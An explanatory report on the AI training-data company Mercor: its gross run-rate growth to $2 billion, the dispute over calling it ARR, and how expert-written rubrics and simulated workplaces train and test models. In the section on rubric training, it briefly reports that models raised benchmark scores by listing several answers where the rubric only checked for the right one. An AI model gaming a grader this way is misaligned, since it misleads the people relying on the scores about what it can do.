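# Mercor's revenue growth from a $500 million to a $2 billion run rate, 2025–2026

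## What Mercor sells and how its revenue is counted

Mercor is a San Francisco company that finds lawyers, doctors, engineers, bankers and other specialists and pays them to produce material that AI companies use to train and test their models. Brendan Foody, Adarsh Hiremath and Surya Midha founded it in January 2023 as a recruiting service, and Foody is its chief executive. Its largest customers are AI labs (companies that build general-purpose models), including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Mercor's reported revenue was running at $500 million a year in September 2025 and $2 billion a year by June 2026. The company is private and publishes no audited accounts, and it pays most of the money it takes in to the specialists who do the work.

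The labs mostly buy help with post-training. A model first learns from a huge amount of text, which leaves it fluent but unreliable. In post-training, developers then use examples, ratings and scored practice to make the model good at particular tasks. A physician might rank several diagnoses a model has written for the same case, or write the answer it should have given. Contrary Research, which publishes profiles of private companies, lists both jobs among Mercor's services, along with writing rubrics (scoring lists for answers) and building simulated workplaces where AI agents practice.

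### From the lab's bill to the contractor's pay

If a lab wants a few hundred tax lawyers to correct a model's work, Mercor picks candidates through a 20-minute video interview with an AI voice agent. Mercor checks their identities, has them sign confidentiality and intellectual-property agreements, and assigns them to the lab's project. The lawyers work as contractors and log their hours. Mercor pays them and bills the lab at a higher rate. Contrary Research put average contractor pay at $85 an hour in October 2025, with some specialists earning up to $200.

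It is less clear how much higher the lab's rate is. Contrary Research gives a figure of about 35%, dating from February 2024, but calls it a markup in one place and a take rate in another. If it is a markup on $85 an hour, the lab pays about $115 and Mercor keeps 26% of that. If Mercor instead takes 35% of the bill, the lab pays about $131.

Better evidence came in July 2026, when Cory Weinberg and Julia Hornstein of The Information reported on financial documents they had seen. The revenue in those documents is gross revenue, meaning everything customers pay before Mercor pays its contractors. The most detailed freely available account of the report's margin figures is a Chinese summary from the technology outlet Zhidongxi, *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026). According to that summary, contractors receive about two thirds of revenue, and Mercor's gross margin, the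 part of gross revenue left after the direct costs of the work, was about 27% in 2025 and 33% in the second quarter of 2026.

Of each dollar a lab paid in the spring of 2026, Mercor paid out about 67 cents, mostly to contractors, and kept 33 cents, up from 27 cents the year before. If contractor pay were the only direct cost, a lab would have paid roughly $116 for an $85 hour of work at the 2025 margin and $127 at the 2026 margin. These hourly rates are calculated from the reported averages, since Mercor does not publish its prices.

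These figures come from a translated summary of a report on leaked documents, which leaves room for error, and the summary contains at least one mistake. It describes the first half of 2026 as up 70% on the same period a year earlier, but The Information compared it with the whole of 2025. Other sources give similar margins, though. Sacra's *Mercor*, a profile from a firm that estimates the finances of private companies, says contractors receive 60–70% of gross revenue. Foody gave a gross margin of 30 to 40% in a June 2026 interview, as quoted in Podcast Digest's *Mercor CEO on Why Application Layer Companies Have No Defensibility*. The 33% figure is near the bottom of his range, and the 27% for 2025 is below it.

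In the same interview, Foody said that Mercor was paying out more than $3 million a day. Over 365 days that is about $1.1 billion, or 73% of the $1.5 billion run rate that the program gave for Mercor at the time. If Mercor pays only on working days, the share is about 52%. Two thirds lies between these rough estimates. At $85 an hour, $3 million pays for about 35,000 hours of expert work a day, which is a more useful measure of Mercor's size than the number of people in its network. Foody (2026), in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, wrote of more than five million experts "getting paid" to train models, but 35,000 hours divided among five million people would be 25 seconds each a day. Sacra counts more than 30,000 contractors active in a week.

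Mercor still has to pay for its own staff, offices and software out of the 33 cents before it makes a profit. Sacra puts the staff at more than 400 people. Another large expense is inference, the computing needed to run AI models. Foody wrote in November 2026 that Mercor was spending three times as much on inference as on salaries. Some of that spending may already be included in the direct costs, but no public source confirms this. Contrary Research reports a profit of $6 million for the first half of 2025.

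Some of Mercor's income is not billed by the hour. When a company hires someone permanently through Mercor, it pays a placement fee, which Contrary Research puts at around 30% of the first year's pay, based on a single unverified estimate. Foody has also described labs paying a fixed price for a finished task, giving $1,000 as an example. If an $85-an-hour contractor finished that task in eight hours, Mercor would pay them $680 and keep $320, but if it took twelve hours, Mercor would lose $20.

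### What a $2 billion run rate amounts to

Nearly every figure for Mercor's growth is a run rate, also known as annualized revenue. According to Stephanie Palazzolo of The Information, this usually means the past month's revenue multiplied by 12. For a company growing this quickly, the run rate is much higher than any total in the accounts. Customers paid Mercor $614 million in the first half of 2026, although the half ended at a pace of $2 billion a year. A run rate also magnifies anything unusual about the month. An extra $10 million of work that happens to fall in June adds $120 million to June's run rate.

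A $2 billion run rate means that customers paid about $167 million in one month. At a gross margin of 33%, Mercor kept about $55 million of that after direct costs, or $660 million annualized. The $500 million run rate of September 2025 works out to about $42 million a month. At a 27% margin, Mercor kept a little over $11 million, or $135 million annualized. Gross revenue rose fourfold between the two dates, while the amount Mercor kept rose 4.9-fold. Most of that increase came from higher volume, and the wider margin raised the amount kept by a further 22% or so.

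These amounts are calculated from the reported figures by applying average margins for longer periods (27% for all of 2025 and 33% for a whole quarter) to single months. If the margin had already reached 33% by September 2025, Mercor would have been keeping $165 million a year at that point, and the increase would be fourfold, the same as for gross revenue. In either case, Mercor's own share of the $2 billion was about a third.

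### The dispute over "ARR"

Foody usually calls the gross run rate ARR, or annual recurring revenue. The Information defines ARR, a term from the software business, as the past month's subscription revenue multiplied by 12. The calculation is the same as for a run rate, but ARR counts only subscription payments, which are expected to continue. Investors rely on ARR when they price a company's shares because it indicates both the size of the business and how likely customers are to stay. If a thousand firms each pay $1,000 a month for a program, the seller has $12 million of ARR and will collect about that much over the next year unless customers leave.

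One of two objections to Mercor's revenue figure is that it is gross. Harry Stebbings, who hosts the investment podcast 20VC, raised this with Foody. The topics listed for 20VC's *Mercor CEO on Why Application Layer Companies Have No Defensibility* (2026) include whether the stated revenue is "really GMV". GMV, or gross merchandise value, is the total value of sales on a marketplace, most of which belongs to the sellers. Sacra also warns, in its list of risks, that the headline figures substantially overstate what Mercor retains.

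Foody replied that Mercor is not a marketplace of that sort. Podcast Digest quotes him as saying that "the experts are actually only one part of the broader value chain." He argued that customers pay for data that improves a model, and that Mercor does the hiring, runs the platform, manages the projects and checks the quality. He compared the network of experts to Uber's drivers, who power the service but are not the product.

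Mercor has a decent case for reporting gross on those grounds, because American accounting rules use a similar test. A company that controls a service before handing it to the customer books the whole price as revenue, while an agent that only arranges the sale books its fee. Where Mercor quotes $1,000 for a finished task and bears the loss if the work overruns, it looks like the seller of the task. The argument is weaker for hourly work that the lab directs itself, and Contrary Research notes that some projects give contractors access to the client's tools, such as Slack. The Uber comparison does not help Foody much, since Uber reports gross bookings and revenue separately. Without audited accounts, outsiders cannot tell how much of Mercor's work falls under each arrangement.

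A separate objection is that Mercor's income does not recur the way a subscription does. Labs buy its work for projects that follow their training plans. Sacra's *Mercor Revenue Linked to Training Cycles* says that a lab starting a new push can bring in thousands of specialists at once, and that much of the billing can vanish just as fast if the lab pauses a training run, changes its priorities or renegotiates the price. Meta stopped all its work with Mercor in the spring of 2026 after a security breach. Software customers can cancel too, but normally at the end of a term, and the seller already has most of next month's revenue under contract.

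This matters because a single project can involve more than 5,000 contractors, according to Sacra. If 5,000 contractors each worked ten hours a week, an assumption for illustration, and the lab paid $127 an hour, the project would add about $330 million to the run rate while it lasted. Mercor would at least not be left with an idle payroll when the project ended, since it pays contractors only for work done.

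Mercor's customers can return without a contract that commits them to do so. Contrary Research argues that labs that have run hundreds of projects through Mercor have in effect taught its systems what they want, because each project leaves a record of which experts did well, and that a rival could not easily copy this. This is a plausible reason to expect repeat business, but it is a forecast of customers' behavior, whereas ARR in its original sense rests on their contracts. The public evidence on Mercor does not support calling its revenue recurring, so "gross run rate" is a more accurate term for the same number.

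Other AI startups also stretch the term. The reporter Stephanie Palazzolo, in *The New Fake Math of AI Startup ARR*, described investors growing suspicious of the figure across AI startups, some of which had begun quoting revenue from contracts they had yet to fulfill. An investor who spoke to Fortune (2025) about the industry at large said that "so much of this is essentially vibe revenue." The figure matters because investors value companies at a multiple of it. Mercor's $10 billion valuation in October 2025 was about 22 times the $450 million that Contrary Research gives as its annualized revenue that month, and about 82 times the 27% of that revenue that Mercor kept.

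### The reported run rates

The published figures differ in both terminology and origin. 20VC's *Mercor CEO & Co-Founder, Brendan Foody* (2025), the notes to an earlier interview, gives the $500 million as "revenue", while the same program's June 2026 notes give the $1.5 billion as "ARR". The $1 billion figure originated with Forbes. Gazetteer SF, a San Francisco news site, relayed the magazine's report that Mercor had taken in $83.3 million in a month, and Distill Intelligence's *Latest Mercor News & Updates* reproduces a Forbes summary line that dates the milestone. The $2 billion figure comes from a report by The Information and from a company statement that appears in Lazarus's *AI unicorn Mercor acquires Deeptune after founder Brendan Foody backed the startup* (2026).

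| Date of the figure | Run rate | Kind of source |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | $75 million | Outside research profile (Contrary Research) |
| March 2025 | $100 million | Chief executive's post on X, via The Information |
| September 2025 | $500 million | Notes to an interview with the chief executive (20VC) |
| September 2025 | $1 billion | Forbes summary line, via Distill Intelligence |
| October 2025 | $450 million | Outside research profile (Contrary Research) |
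| End of 2025 | $760 million | Outside estimate (Sacra) |
| Early 2026 | $1 billion | Company figure in Forbes, via Gazetteer SF |
| 1 June 2026 | $1.5 billion | Notes to an interview with the chief executive (20VC) |
| June 2026 | $2 billion | The Information's report, via 茄子; company statement in Lazarus |
| End of October 2026 | $3 billion | Outside estimate (Sacra) |

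## From recruiting engineers to a $500 million run rate, 2023 to September 2025

Mercor began by placing Indian software engineers with American startups. Its three founders had been debate teammates at a San Jose high school, and in early 2023 they were second-year college students, Foody and Midha at Georgetown and Hiremath at Harvard. At a hackathon in São Paulo, they had worked out that they could find skilled engineers abroad, handle contracts and payments, and keep part of the fee. *Meet the world's youngest self-made billionaire* (Roytburg, 2025) reported that the first client paid $500 a week for a developer and that Mercor passed roughly 70% of it to the engineer, which left the company about $150.

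The founders made the early matches by hand from their dorm rooms, using WhatsApp and Google Sheets, according to Contrary Research. Within nine months they had a run rate of $1 million. At $500 a week per engineer, that equals about 38 engineers working year-round, so Mercor was still a very small staffing agency.

### The AI interviewer

By the middle of 2023 there were too many applicants to handle this way, so the founders built the AI interviewer that Mercor still uses, along with software to read résumés. Felicis, the venture firm that led Mercor's February 2025 funding round, wrote in *Investing in Mercor* that AI could interview candidates "for pennies". Candidates who passed could reuse the result for other suitable jobs, so Mercor built up a pool of people it had already checked.

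By February 2025 Mercor had held more than 100,000 interviews. At 20 minutes each, that is over 33,000 hours, or about 17 years of full-time work for one recruiter. Contrary Research says Mercor had 30 full-time employees in the United States and 20 contractors in India when its run rate reached $50 million.

The system turned out to suit AI labs because they had started to need a different kind of worker. Data suppliers had started with simple tasks, for which they mainly needed a lot of people. *How Meta’s $14 Billion Scale AI Investment Upended the AI Data Industry* (Perrigo, 2025) described contractors in India, Venezuela and the Philippines earning pennies a task for labeling images or answering easy questions. As models improved, their mistakes became harder to spot, and the labs wanted people who could find the flaw in a program or a diagnosis. Demand for experts rose further with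 reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before answering, because labs wanted specialists to write down how they solved a problem, step by step.

A supplier now had to find out quickly who was good at what, in many fields at once. TBPN Digest's *Mercor's 21-year-old founder* (2025), a summary of a March 2025 interview with Foody on the technology talk show TBPN, gives the example of a lab that suddenly wants mathematicians for one training run. A recruiting firm that takes months to fill a post is little use to such a lab. Foody's first memorable project, by his account, was finding 25 Olympiad medalists in 24 hours.

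It is harder to judge how well the interviews pick people. Mercor's stated goal was to predict job performance better than a human recruiter could, but the figures above measure only speed and volume.

### From Scale AI's recruiter to its competitor

*Organizing human intelligence to power the AI economy*, Quinn's interview with Foody and Hiremath, published by Felicis, gives the fullest account of the change of business. In August 2023 a customer introduced the founders to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and two days later they met its founding team (without Musk) at Tesla's offices. xAI was still training its model on bulk text and had no use for human data yet. Hiremath says the founders realized "almost immediately" that the data market needed a way to assess talent, and they spent the following months rebuilding the product to hire faster and in larger numbers.

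Mercor entered the market through Scale AI, then the best-known supplier of training data, which used Mercor to hire more than 1,000 engineers for its work with the labs. The engineers began to complain about missed pay and a badly run platform. Foody and Hiremath decided to sell directly to the model companies, and within a couple of months they were working with Cognition, which makes an AI coding agent, and a leading lab that Quinn does not name.

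*Feeding the machine*, published by The Verge in December 2025, tells much the same story but puts the order at 1,200 engineers and dates it to early 2024. In its version, Scale approached Mercor, and the size of the request made Foody suspect a larger change in the industry. In Quinn's account, the founders had seen that change the previous August. Felicis has invested in Mercor, which gives it some reason to prefer the version that credits the founders with more foresight. Both accounts seem to rest largely on Foody's recollections, so their agreement about the missed pay is weaker evidence than it looks, though The Verge adds that Scale was facing a lawsuit in California over unpaid wages.

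In March 2025 Foody said that Mercor had gone from $1 million to $100 million in 11 months. In September he said it had reached $500 million in 17 months, and *Mercor careers*, a page of the company's recruiting text on Wellfound, also gives the starting point as $1 million. Counting back from either date gives April 2024 as the start of this growth. Mercor had first reached $1 million in 2023, so its run rate had apparently hardly moved for about half a year before it began selling to AI labs. Nearly all of the growth came after the founders moved on from placing engineers with startups.

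Mercor's engineers Brazeal and Shimozawa (2026) wrote in *When you go from $2 million a month* that the company went from "$0 to $500M run rate in 17 months". Mercor was already 15 months old when those 17 months began, so the choice of starting date also makes the company look a little better.

Mercor's run rate grew from $1 million to $100 million in 11 months, an average of 52% a month. By March 2025, according to Foody, the company was working with all five top American labs, supplying them with specialists in software, finance, medicine, law and consulting.

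### Meta buys into Scale

In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale, and Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to run a new "superintelligence" unit at Meta. This was awkward for Scale's other customers, because a lab that orders training data often has to show its supplier proprietary data and unreleased products, and its orders reveal what it is trying to improve. Garrett Lord, who runs the rival supplier Handshake, compared it to a carmaker letting competitors into its factory.

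Google, Scale's largest customer, had spent about $150 million with the company in 2024 and planned to spend about $200 million in 2025, according to Reuters's sources in *Google, Scale AI’s largest customer, plans split after Meta deal* (2025), reprinted by the Sri Lankan news site Ada Derana. Within days of news of the Meta deal, Google was planning to move its key contracts elsewhere and had talked to several other suppliers. Microsoft was also backing away, and xAI was looking to leave.

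OpenAI's finance chief first said that it would keep working with Scale, but days later a spokesperson confirmed that it was phasing the work out. *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup’s Meta deal* (Metz, 2025) quotes the spokesperson as saying that the wind-down had started before Meta invested. Over the previous six to 12 months, OpenAI had decided that it needed more specialized data than Scale could provide. A person familiar with the matter said that OpenAI had come to rely more on newer suppliers such as Mercor.

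Other suppliers reported a rush of business. Lord said demand at Handshake "tripled overnight". Turing added potential contracts worth $50 million in two weeks, and the head of Snorkel AI spoke of "tens of millions of dollars" in possible deals, according to Bloomberg Law's *Scale AI Rivals See Customer Demand Surge After Meta Investment* (2025). Mercor's head of product, Osvald Nitski, told Business Insider that month that the company was picking up projects from clients leaving Scale. Foody described a surge of inquiries in a June 24 interview summarized in TBPN Digest's *Mercor CEO Brendan Foody* (2025). Neither he nor Nitski put a dollar figure on the increase.

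### How much of the growth came from Scale's customers

The deal cannot explain the first $100 million, which Mercor had reached three months earlier. If Mercor grew at a constant percentage rate from $100 million in March to $500 million in mid-September, its run rate was about $225 million when Meta's deal became public. Foody's claim in the June interview that growth had averaged 45% a month for a year gives a similar figure, about $200 million, assuming that Mercor had grown steadily from $1 million in April 2024. On these estimates, Mercor added between $275 million and $300 million to its run rate in the three months after the deal, which is roughly the most the deal could explain.

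Google had planned to spend $200 million a year at Scale, which would account for about 70% of that increase if all of it had gone to Mercor. Mercor must have received far less, because many suppliers were bidding. The head of Labelbox, another competitor, expected his company alone to gain hundreds of millions of dollars in new revenue by the end of the year from customers leaving Scale. Scale also kept some of its business, as its interim chief executive said in September that it was still working with Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. If Mercor had won a quarter of Google's planned spending, that $50 million would be roughly a sixth of the increase. Reuters gave no amounts for Microsoft or xAI, so customers leaving Scale could have contributed more.

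Mercor's growth rate shows no obvious jump. The company grew by an average of 31% a month between March and September, compared with 52% in the previous 11 months. If it had kept growing by a third every month, as it did from $75 million in February to $100 million in March, it would have reached about $560 million by September. That projection is weak because it relies on a single month's rise, calculated from two different sources. Growth rates also usually fall as a company gets bigger, so the deal may have kept Mercor's from falling further.

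Mercor's recruiting text on Wellfound suggests that growth sped up over the summer, but its figures are hard to take at face value. It gives average weekly growth of 11% in July, 18% in August and 19% in September. Compounded, those rates mean a fivefold rise between the start of July and the middle of September, which would put Mercor's run rate at only about $100 million on July 1, no higher than in March. A company statement in a Forbes video is similarly hard to accept. It gives growth of "nearly 60%" a month for six months, which is almost seventeenfold and would have taken Mercor from $75 million in February to more than $1.2 billion by August.

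One possible explanation is that Mercor averaged the weekly percentages. If revenue rises by half one week and falls by a third the next, it is back where it started, but the two changes average 8% growth. Revenue that depends on large projects starting and stopping would often rise and fall like this. The weekly figures therefore suggest that growth picked up in August, but they don't reliably show by how much.

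Scale's troubles probably added to Mercor's growth in the second half of 2025, though demand was already growing very fast. OpenAI's explanation makes the two effects hard to separate, because Scale was losing business before June as customers needed specialists, and the same need had been bringing business to Mercor. The two companies were competing for the same accounts. In September, Scale sued Mercor for misappropriating trade secrets, alleging that a former employee had downloaded confidential documents on customer strategy before joining Mercor.

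### The readings of September 2025

On September 9 TechCrunch reported that Mercor's annualized revenue had grown from $100 million in March to more than $450 million. SiliconANGLE's *Investors offered to fund AI data startup Mercor at $10B valuation* (2025), which relays the report, notes that the figure is gross. The $450 million that Contrary Research gives for October probably repeats this figure, since Foody was claiming more by then.

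Foody announced a $500 million run rate in mid-September and discussed it on TBPN on September 18. That is compatible with TechCrunch's figure of "over" $450 million, since at 31% a month, $450 million becomes about $490 million in nine days. *Why experts writing AI evals is creating the fastest-growing companies in history*, the Lenny's Newsletter page for another interview with Foody, gives $400 million after 16 months, which fits August if he was also counting from April 2024 there. None of this is independent confirmation, because at least two of the three figures come from Foody's own interviews and announcements.

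Mercor reported to Forbes that it made a $6 million profit in the first half of 2025. Interpolating between the known run rates gives gross revenue of about $60 million for that half-year, so the profit was around 10% of revenue. At the 27% gross margin later reported for 2025, Mercor would have kept about $16 million after direct costs, and more than a third of that was profit. In its recruiting text, Mercor attributed the profit to being unable to hire good people as quickly as its revenue was growing. It had 250 full-time employees by September.

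Customers' needs had changed again by then. According to TBPN Digest's *Mercor hits $500M ARR run rate in 17 months* (2025), Foody said that demand for academic stars, such as the Olympiad medalists, was largely over. Labs now wanted help with ordinary professional work, such as building production software, analyzing a company's finances or dividing a market into segments. Mercor's experts spent less time labeling answers and more time writing rubrics and automatic checks that a lab could use to score a model's attempts. For a task in a web browser, an expert might write a test of whether the model had changed the right thing on the page. Some contractors ran physical experiments and reported the results.

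Labs still bought simple ratings of which answer people preferred, but Foody said they could increasingly get those more efficiently from their own users. They paid a premium for design work. Foody's example was a contractor who spends five hours building a scoring framework for one professional skill. At Mercor's average rates for 2025, the contractor would earn $425 and the lab would pay about $580. Foody was describing his own product, but OpenAI's stated reason for leaving Scale supports his account from the buyer's side. OpenAI said it needed more specialized data.

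## How expert work becomes training data, and why AI labs bought more of it

AI labs need experts most for work that a computer cannot check. A computer can check whether a program runs, or whether the answer to a mathematics problem matches the known solution. A lab can therefore have a model attempt thousands of these problems many times each, and train it toward the attempts that succeeded. This trial and error, which researchers call reinforcement learning, has worked especially well for programming and mathematics.

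A legal memo or a company valuation has no such test. The labs set out to create one, according to *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a 凤凰网 feature on the contractors who do the work. The labs have paid professionals billions of dollars in total to write down what good work in their fields looks like.

Labs already had a workaround. They asked people which of two answers they preferred and trained a second model to predict their choices. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, point out that this takes a lot of comparisons and that the second model often rewards length or tidy formatting. A rubric replaces the overall preference with a list of true-or-false statements about the answer.

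*The AI Productivity Index (APEX)* (Fennelly, Vidgen and colleagues, 2025) uses as an example a 22-item rubric, published by Mercor, for a question about a dead musician's estate. Under two of the items, the answer should be a legal memorandum of no more than 1,500 words. Others require the memo to state that the musician was an independent contractor, and to conclude that her albums were not "works made for hire", whatever her contract called them, because sound recordings are not among the nine categories in the statute. It takes a copyright lawyer to write this rubric, but anyone could then use it to mark the memo, including another AI model.

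### From a weakness to a finished task

An order usually starts with something a model does badly. *Expert data drives model performance* (Foody, Vidgen and Robinson, 2026) describes an open model that had to judge whether a company's payouts to its shareholders complied with US tax law. The model read the payment schedule and the tax returns, assumed the payments matched each shareholder's stake, and wrote a professional-looking memo saying the company was in substantial compliance. But the company had overpaid one shareholder in two different years.

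To train this habit out of a model, a lab needs many tasks in which the documents look fine until someone checks the sums. Mercor has not published how it handles labs' private orders, but it has described how it made its own AI test, APEX, which required the same kind of work. It interviewed specialists for 30 to 45 minutes, then paid the promising ones to take a one- to two-hour test of how well they could write tasks and rubrics. Those who passed wrote tasks based on their own jobs and found or created the source documents.

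A reviewer then approved each task, rejected it or asked for changes. The specialist wrote the rubric only after the task was approved, and the rubric was also reviewed. The specialists started 300 tasks and reviewers approved 200, so the cost of a finished task includes some work that nobody uses.

For a later test, APEX-Agents, the experts also wrote a reference answer to each task and marked it against their own rubric, to make sure a correct answer would get full marks. *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mercor then had other experts do 96 of the 480 tasks from scratch, and that they found a minor problem in 10% of them.

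A contractor's account in 凤凰网's feature matches this description. Katya, a writer who had lost her previous work to AI, joined several hundred people on a Mercor project. They wrote questions a chatbot user might ask, an ideal answer to each, and a detailed list of what made that answer ideal. Each task took hours, and other workers then reviewed it. Managers referred to the customer only as "the client". The project stopped two days after she started, and a supervisor canceled it a few days later.

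### How a score changes the model

The lab now has its model attempt each task several times. A second AI model, called the judge, checks whether each attempt meets each item in the rubric. An attempt's score is the total weight of the items it meets divided by the total weight of all items. The rubric below is invented for illustration and has weights of 3, 3, 2, 1 and 1.

| Item in the rubric | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
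|---|---|---|---|
| States that the company broke the rule | 3 | Met | Met |
| Identifies the overpaid shareholder | 3 | Missed | Met |
| Cites the right section of the tax code | 2 | Met | Met |
| Shows the calculation for each year | 1 | Missed | Met |
| Sets out the result as a memo | 1 | Met | Missed |
| Total | 10 | 6 | 9 |

Answer A scores 0.6 and answer B scores 0.9. In GRPO, the training method that Gunjal and colleagues used, a score matters only relative to the scores of the model's other answers to the same task. The average here is 0.75, so training makes answers like B more likely and answers like A less likely. Each task changes the model only slightly, but over thousands of tasks it learns to routinely check who received what.

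This method also uses up tasks. If every attempt at a task gets the same score, whether full marks or zero, none is above average and the model learns nothing from it. A lab therefore needs tasks that its model sometimes gets right, and new, harder ones as the model improves, which is a reason to expect repeat orders.

### Evidence that rubric training works

Gunjal and colleagues at Scale AI, a Mercor competitor, ran one of the early experiments in using rubrics for training as well as testing. They trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on about 20,000 medical questions with an average of 7.5 rubric items each. The model wrote 16 answers to every question, and GPT-4o mini judged them. For comparison, they trained the same model with a judge that had no rubric and marked each answer from 1 to 10.

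HealthBench is a set of 5,000 clinical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. The best rubric-trained model scored up to 31% higher on it than the model trained on simple marks. A similar experiment in science produced a 7% gain on a multiple-choice test. The method worked best when the judge read the whole rubric and chose an overall mark, rather than adding up fixed weights as in the table above.

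The researchers also compared rubrics written by physicians with rubrics written by an AI model, which matters more for Mercor's business. They trained a model on part of HealthBench and tested it on 1,000 conversations they had held back. It scored 23.9% when trained with simple marks and 34.8% when trained with the physicians' rubrics. With rubrics that an AI model wrote from a good reference answer, it scored 35.9%, but without a reference answer the AI's rubrics led to a score of only 32.0%. Expert knowledge clearly helped, but a lab might get most of the benefit by paying for reference answers and letting a model write the rubrics. However, the experiment used a small model, and the same judge marked both the training answers and the final test, so some of the gain may come from learning how to score well with that judge.

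*Autorubric* (2026) reports similar results from a trial with 402 prompts and an average of 7.4 expert-checked criteria for each. The researchers trained a model on four fifths of the prompts and tested it on the other 81. The number of perfect answers rose from 21 to 30, while the answers became a third shorter, so the model was not just padding them to cover more criteria. The researchers reported results from the best point in training, which somewhat overstates the improvement, and scores on the training prompts fell after the third pass through the data. The judge cost about $12 for the whole run, so almost all the expense was in the criteria.

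Rubrics can also help where automatic checks exist. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of the field, describes an experiment that used automatic checks for problems with definite answers and rubrics for open-ended questions. Combining the two methods worked better than using either alone.

Mercor has run larger trials with its own data. In January 2026 it gave 874 tasks in law, banking and consulting to Applied Compute, a company that trains models for businesses. Applied Compute used them to train GLM 4.6, an open model that had completed only 3.8% of the APEX-Agents tasks. After training, its overall score nearly doubled and its law score tripled. The trained model also got the shareholder case right. It read the relevant sections of the tax code, ran scripts to check the payments, and found the overpaid shareholder.

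The next month Applied Compute trained a newer version, GLM-4.7, on almost 2,000 tasks. Foody, Vidgen and colleagues (2026) report in *Scaling Data leads to SOTA Legal Performance on APEX-Agents* that the trained model completed 26.6% of the law tasks, the best score of any model at the time.

The most detailed account is Mercor's *Training frontier knowledge work agents* (September 2026), which comes with the full training code. Training on 1,928 tasks raised the score of a much stronger open model, Qwen3.5-397B, from 16.11% to 27.29%. Most of the improvement remained when the engineers gave the model a different set of tools, and it also did better on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work that was not part of the training. The engineers compared several training methods on a smaller model, and the best single change added 3.9 points. Training as a whole added 10 to 12 points to each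 model's score.

Mercor sells this data, so it has an interest in the result, although others can check it using the published code and model weights. The training tasks also had the same format as the test tasks, which makes improvement easier. Some of the gain could also come from models giving several answers where the task called for one. In July 2026 Mercor noticed models raising their scores this way, which worked because the rubrics only checked that the right answer appeared somewhere. The September trial used the 480-task version of the test, before Mercor revised the tasks and the judge to address this.

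Fewer than 2,000 tasks can do this much, but labs have reasons to buy many more. The trained model still failed almost three quarters of the test, which covers only three professions. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* compares 29 AI tests with the US Labor Department's list of 18,797 job tasks and finds that the tests cover 924 of those tasks. Mercor estimates that Americans spend 90% of their working hours on tasks with little or no coverage. The map deliberately leaves out tests that models have already mastered, which makes the gap look wider. Mercor also stands to make money by filling the gap, but even a much smaller one would leave room for many orders.

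### The APEX tests

Mercor uses its APEX tests to show what models cannot yet do, and the tests also advertise the kind of data it sells. The original APEX, from September 2025, has 200 written tasks in investment banking, consulting, law and primary medical care. Each task would take an expert about three and a half hours. Responses are graded against rubrics with 29 items on average, and a model's score is the share of items it meets.

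Three AI models mark the answers by majority vote. Fennelly and colleagues compared 5,818 of these grades with human experts' grades and found 89% agreement, ranging from 84.3% in law to 94.5% in consulting. All the answers came from one model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and nobody reviewed the human grades, so some of the disagreements may be the experts' mistakes. At 89% agreement, the AI judges and the expert differ on about three items in a typical answer. These differences matter more for training, where a model can learn to exploit any consistent error, than for ranking models, where errors in both directions partly cancel out.

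The judge for APEX-Agents did better, with 98.5% accuracy on 747 grades, but a judge that failed every item would have scored 72%, because that share of the correct grades were fails. The items are also simpler to mark, and each task has only about four. An agent must meet all of them to complete the task.

APEX-SWE, which Mercor built with the coding company Cognition, covers software engineering. The latest scores below come from Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* page as of November 2026.

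| Test | Top score at launch | Top score in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| APEX (now APEX-1) | 64.2% (GPT-5, September 2025) | 81.1% (Gemini 4 Argon) |
| APEX-Agents | 24.0% (Gemini 3 Flash, January 2026) | 84.2% (Gemini 4 Carbon) |
| APEX-SWE | 40.5% (Claude Opus 4.6, early 2026) | 67.6% (Claude Opus 5.5) |

Scores on APEX-Agents rose partly because the test changed. Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) shows that the top score had already reached 49.6% by June. In September Mercor cut the test from 480 tasks to 240, rewrote unclear ones and brought in a judge that gives hedged answers no credit. Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues acknowledge in *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1* (2026) that the clearer tasks raised scores overall. Claude Fable 5.1 led the new version with 68.6%.

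Mercor's web pages are also inconsistent about whether the leaderboard ranks models by tasks completed or by the average share of rubric items met, which is usually higher. Artificial Analysis' *APEX-Agents-AA Benchmark*, an outside version of the test, has a top score of only 59.1%, from Qwen4 Max. Gemini 3.5 Flash is second, so Artificial Analysis had probably not yet tested the Gemini 4 models.

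Even with these reservations, models improved a great deal in ten months. Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Agents* page lists top scores of 95.3% in consulting, 86.9% in banking and 76.7% in law. A lab whose model scores 95% on consulting tasks will learn little from more tasks at that level. It can pay experts for harder tasks or for tasks in another profession.

### Simulated workplaces

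Much professional work consists of finding things out, which written questions don't test very well, so labs use reinforcement learning environments. These are simulated workplaces where a model can open files, run programs and make mistakes without harming anyone. In a talk that appears on Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, Foody divides an environment into the world, the apps and the tasks.

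*APEX-SWE* (Kottamasu, Mahapatra and colleagues, 2026) describes how engineers build its fault-finding tasks. An engineer starts with a real bug from a public software project and the fix its developers wrote. The engineer sets up a working copy of the software, writes 500 to 1,000 lines of log entries showing normal operation, and mixes in 10 to 20 lines showing symptoms of the bug. The environment also has a ticket system and a chat tool containing the developers' discussions. The model gets a short summary of a user's complaint and has to find and fix the bug.

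After the model finishes, the system runs tests that the model has not seen. The fix must make the tests that failed because of the bug pass, without breaking any that passed before. Grading is automatic, but an experienced engineer had to build the task.

Claude Opus 4.5 solved one of these tasks by narrowing its search. Its first log request returned 15,729 characters, the next 2,354, and a later one 264, which contained the error. DeepSeek V3.2 made a single broad request, continued despite a warning that the result was incomplete, and changed the wrong code. In early 2026, the best model found and fixed 31.7% of the faults. By September, the top score was 63.5%, according to Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for SWEs*.

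Office environments take even more work to create. For APEX-Agents, teams of bankers, consultants and lawyers spent five to ten days on an invented project, playing roles such as partner or analyst, while another expert played the customer. They sent one another emails and built the spreadsheets and slides from scratch. The 33 resulting environments contain an average of 166 files and support about 15 tasks each. Mercor bought Deeptune, which designs environments, in July 2026.

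### From expert hours to $2 billion

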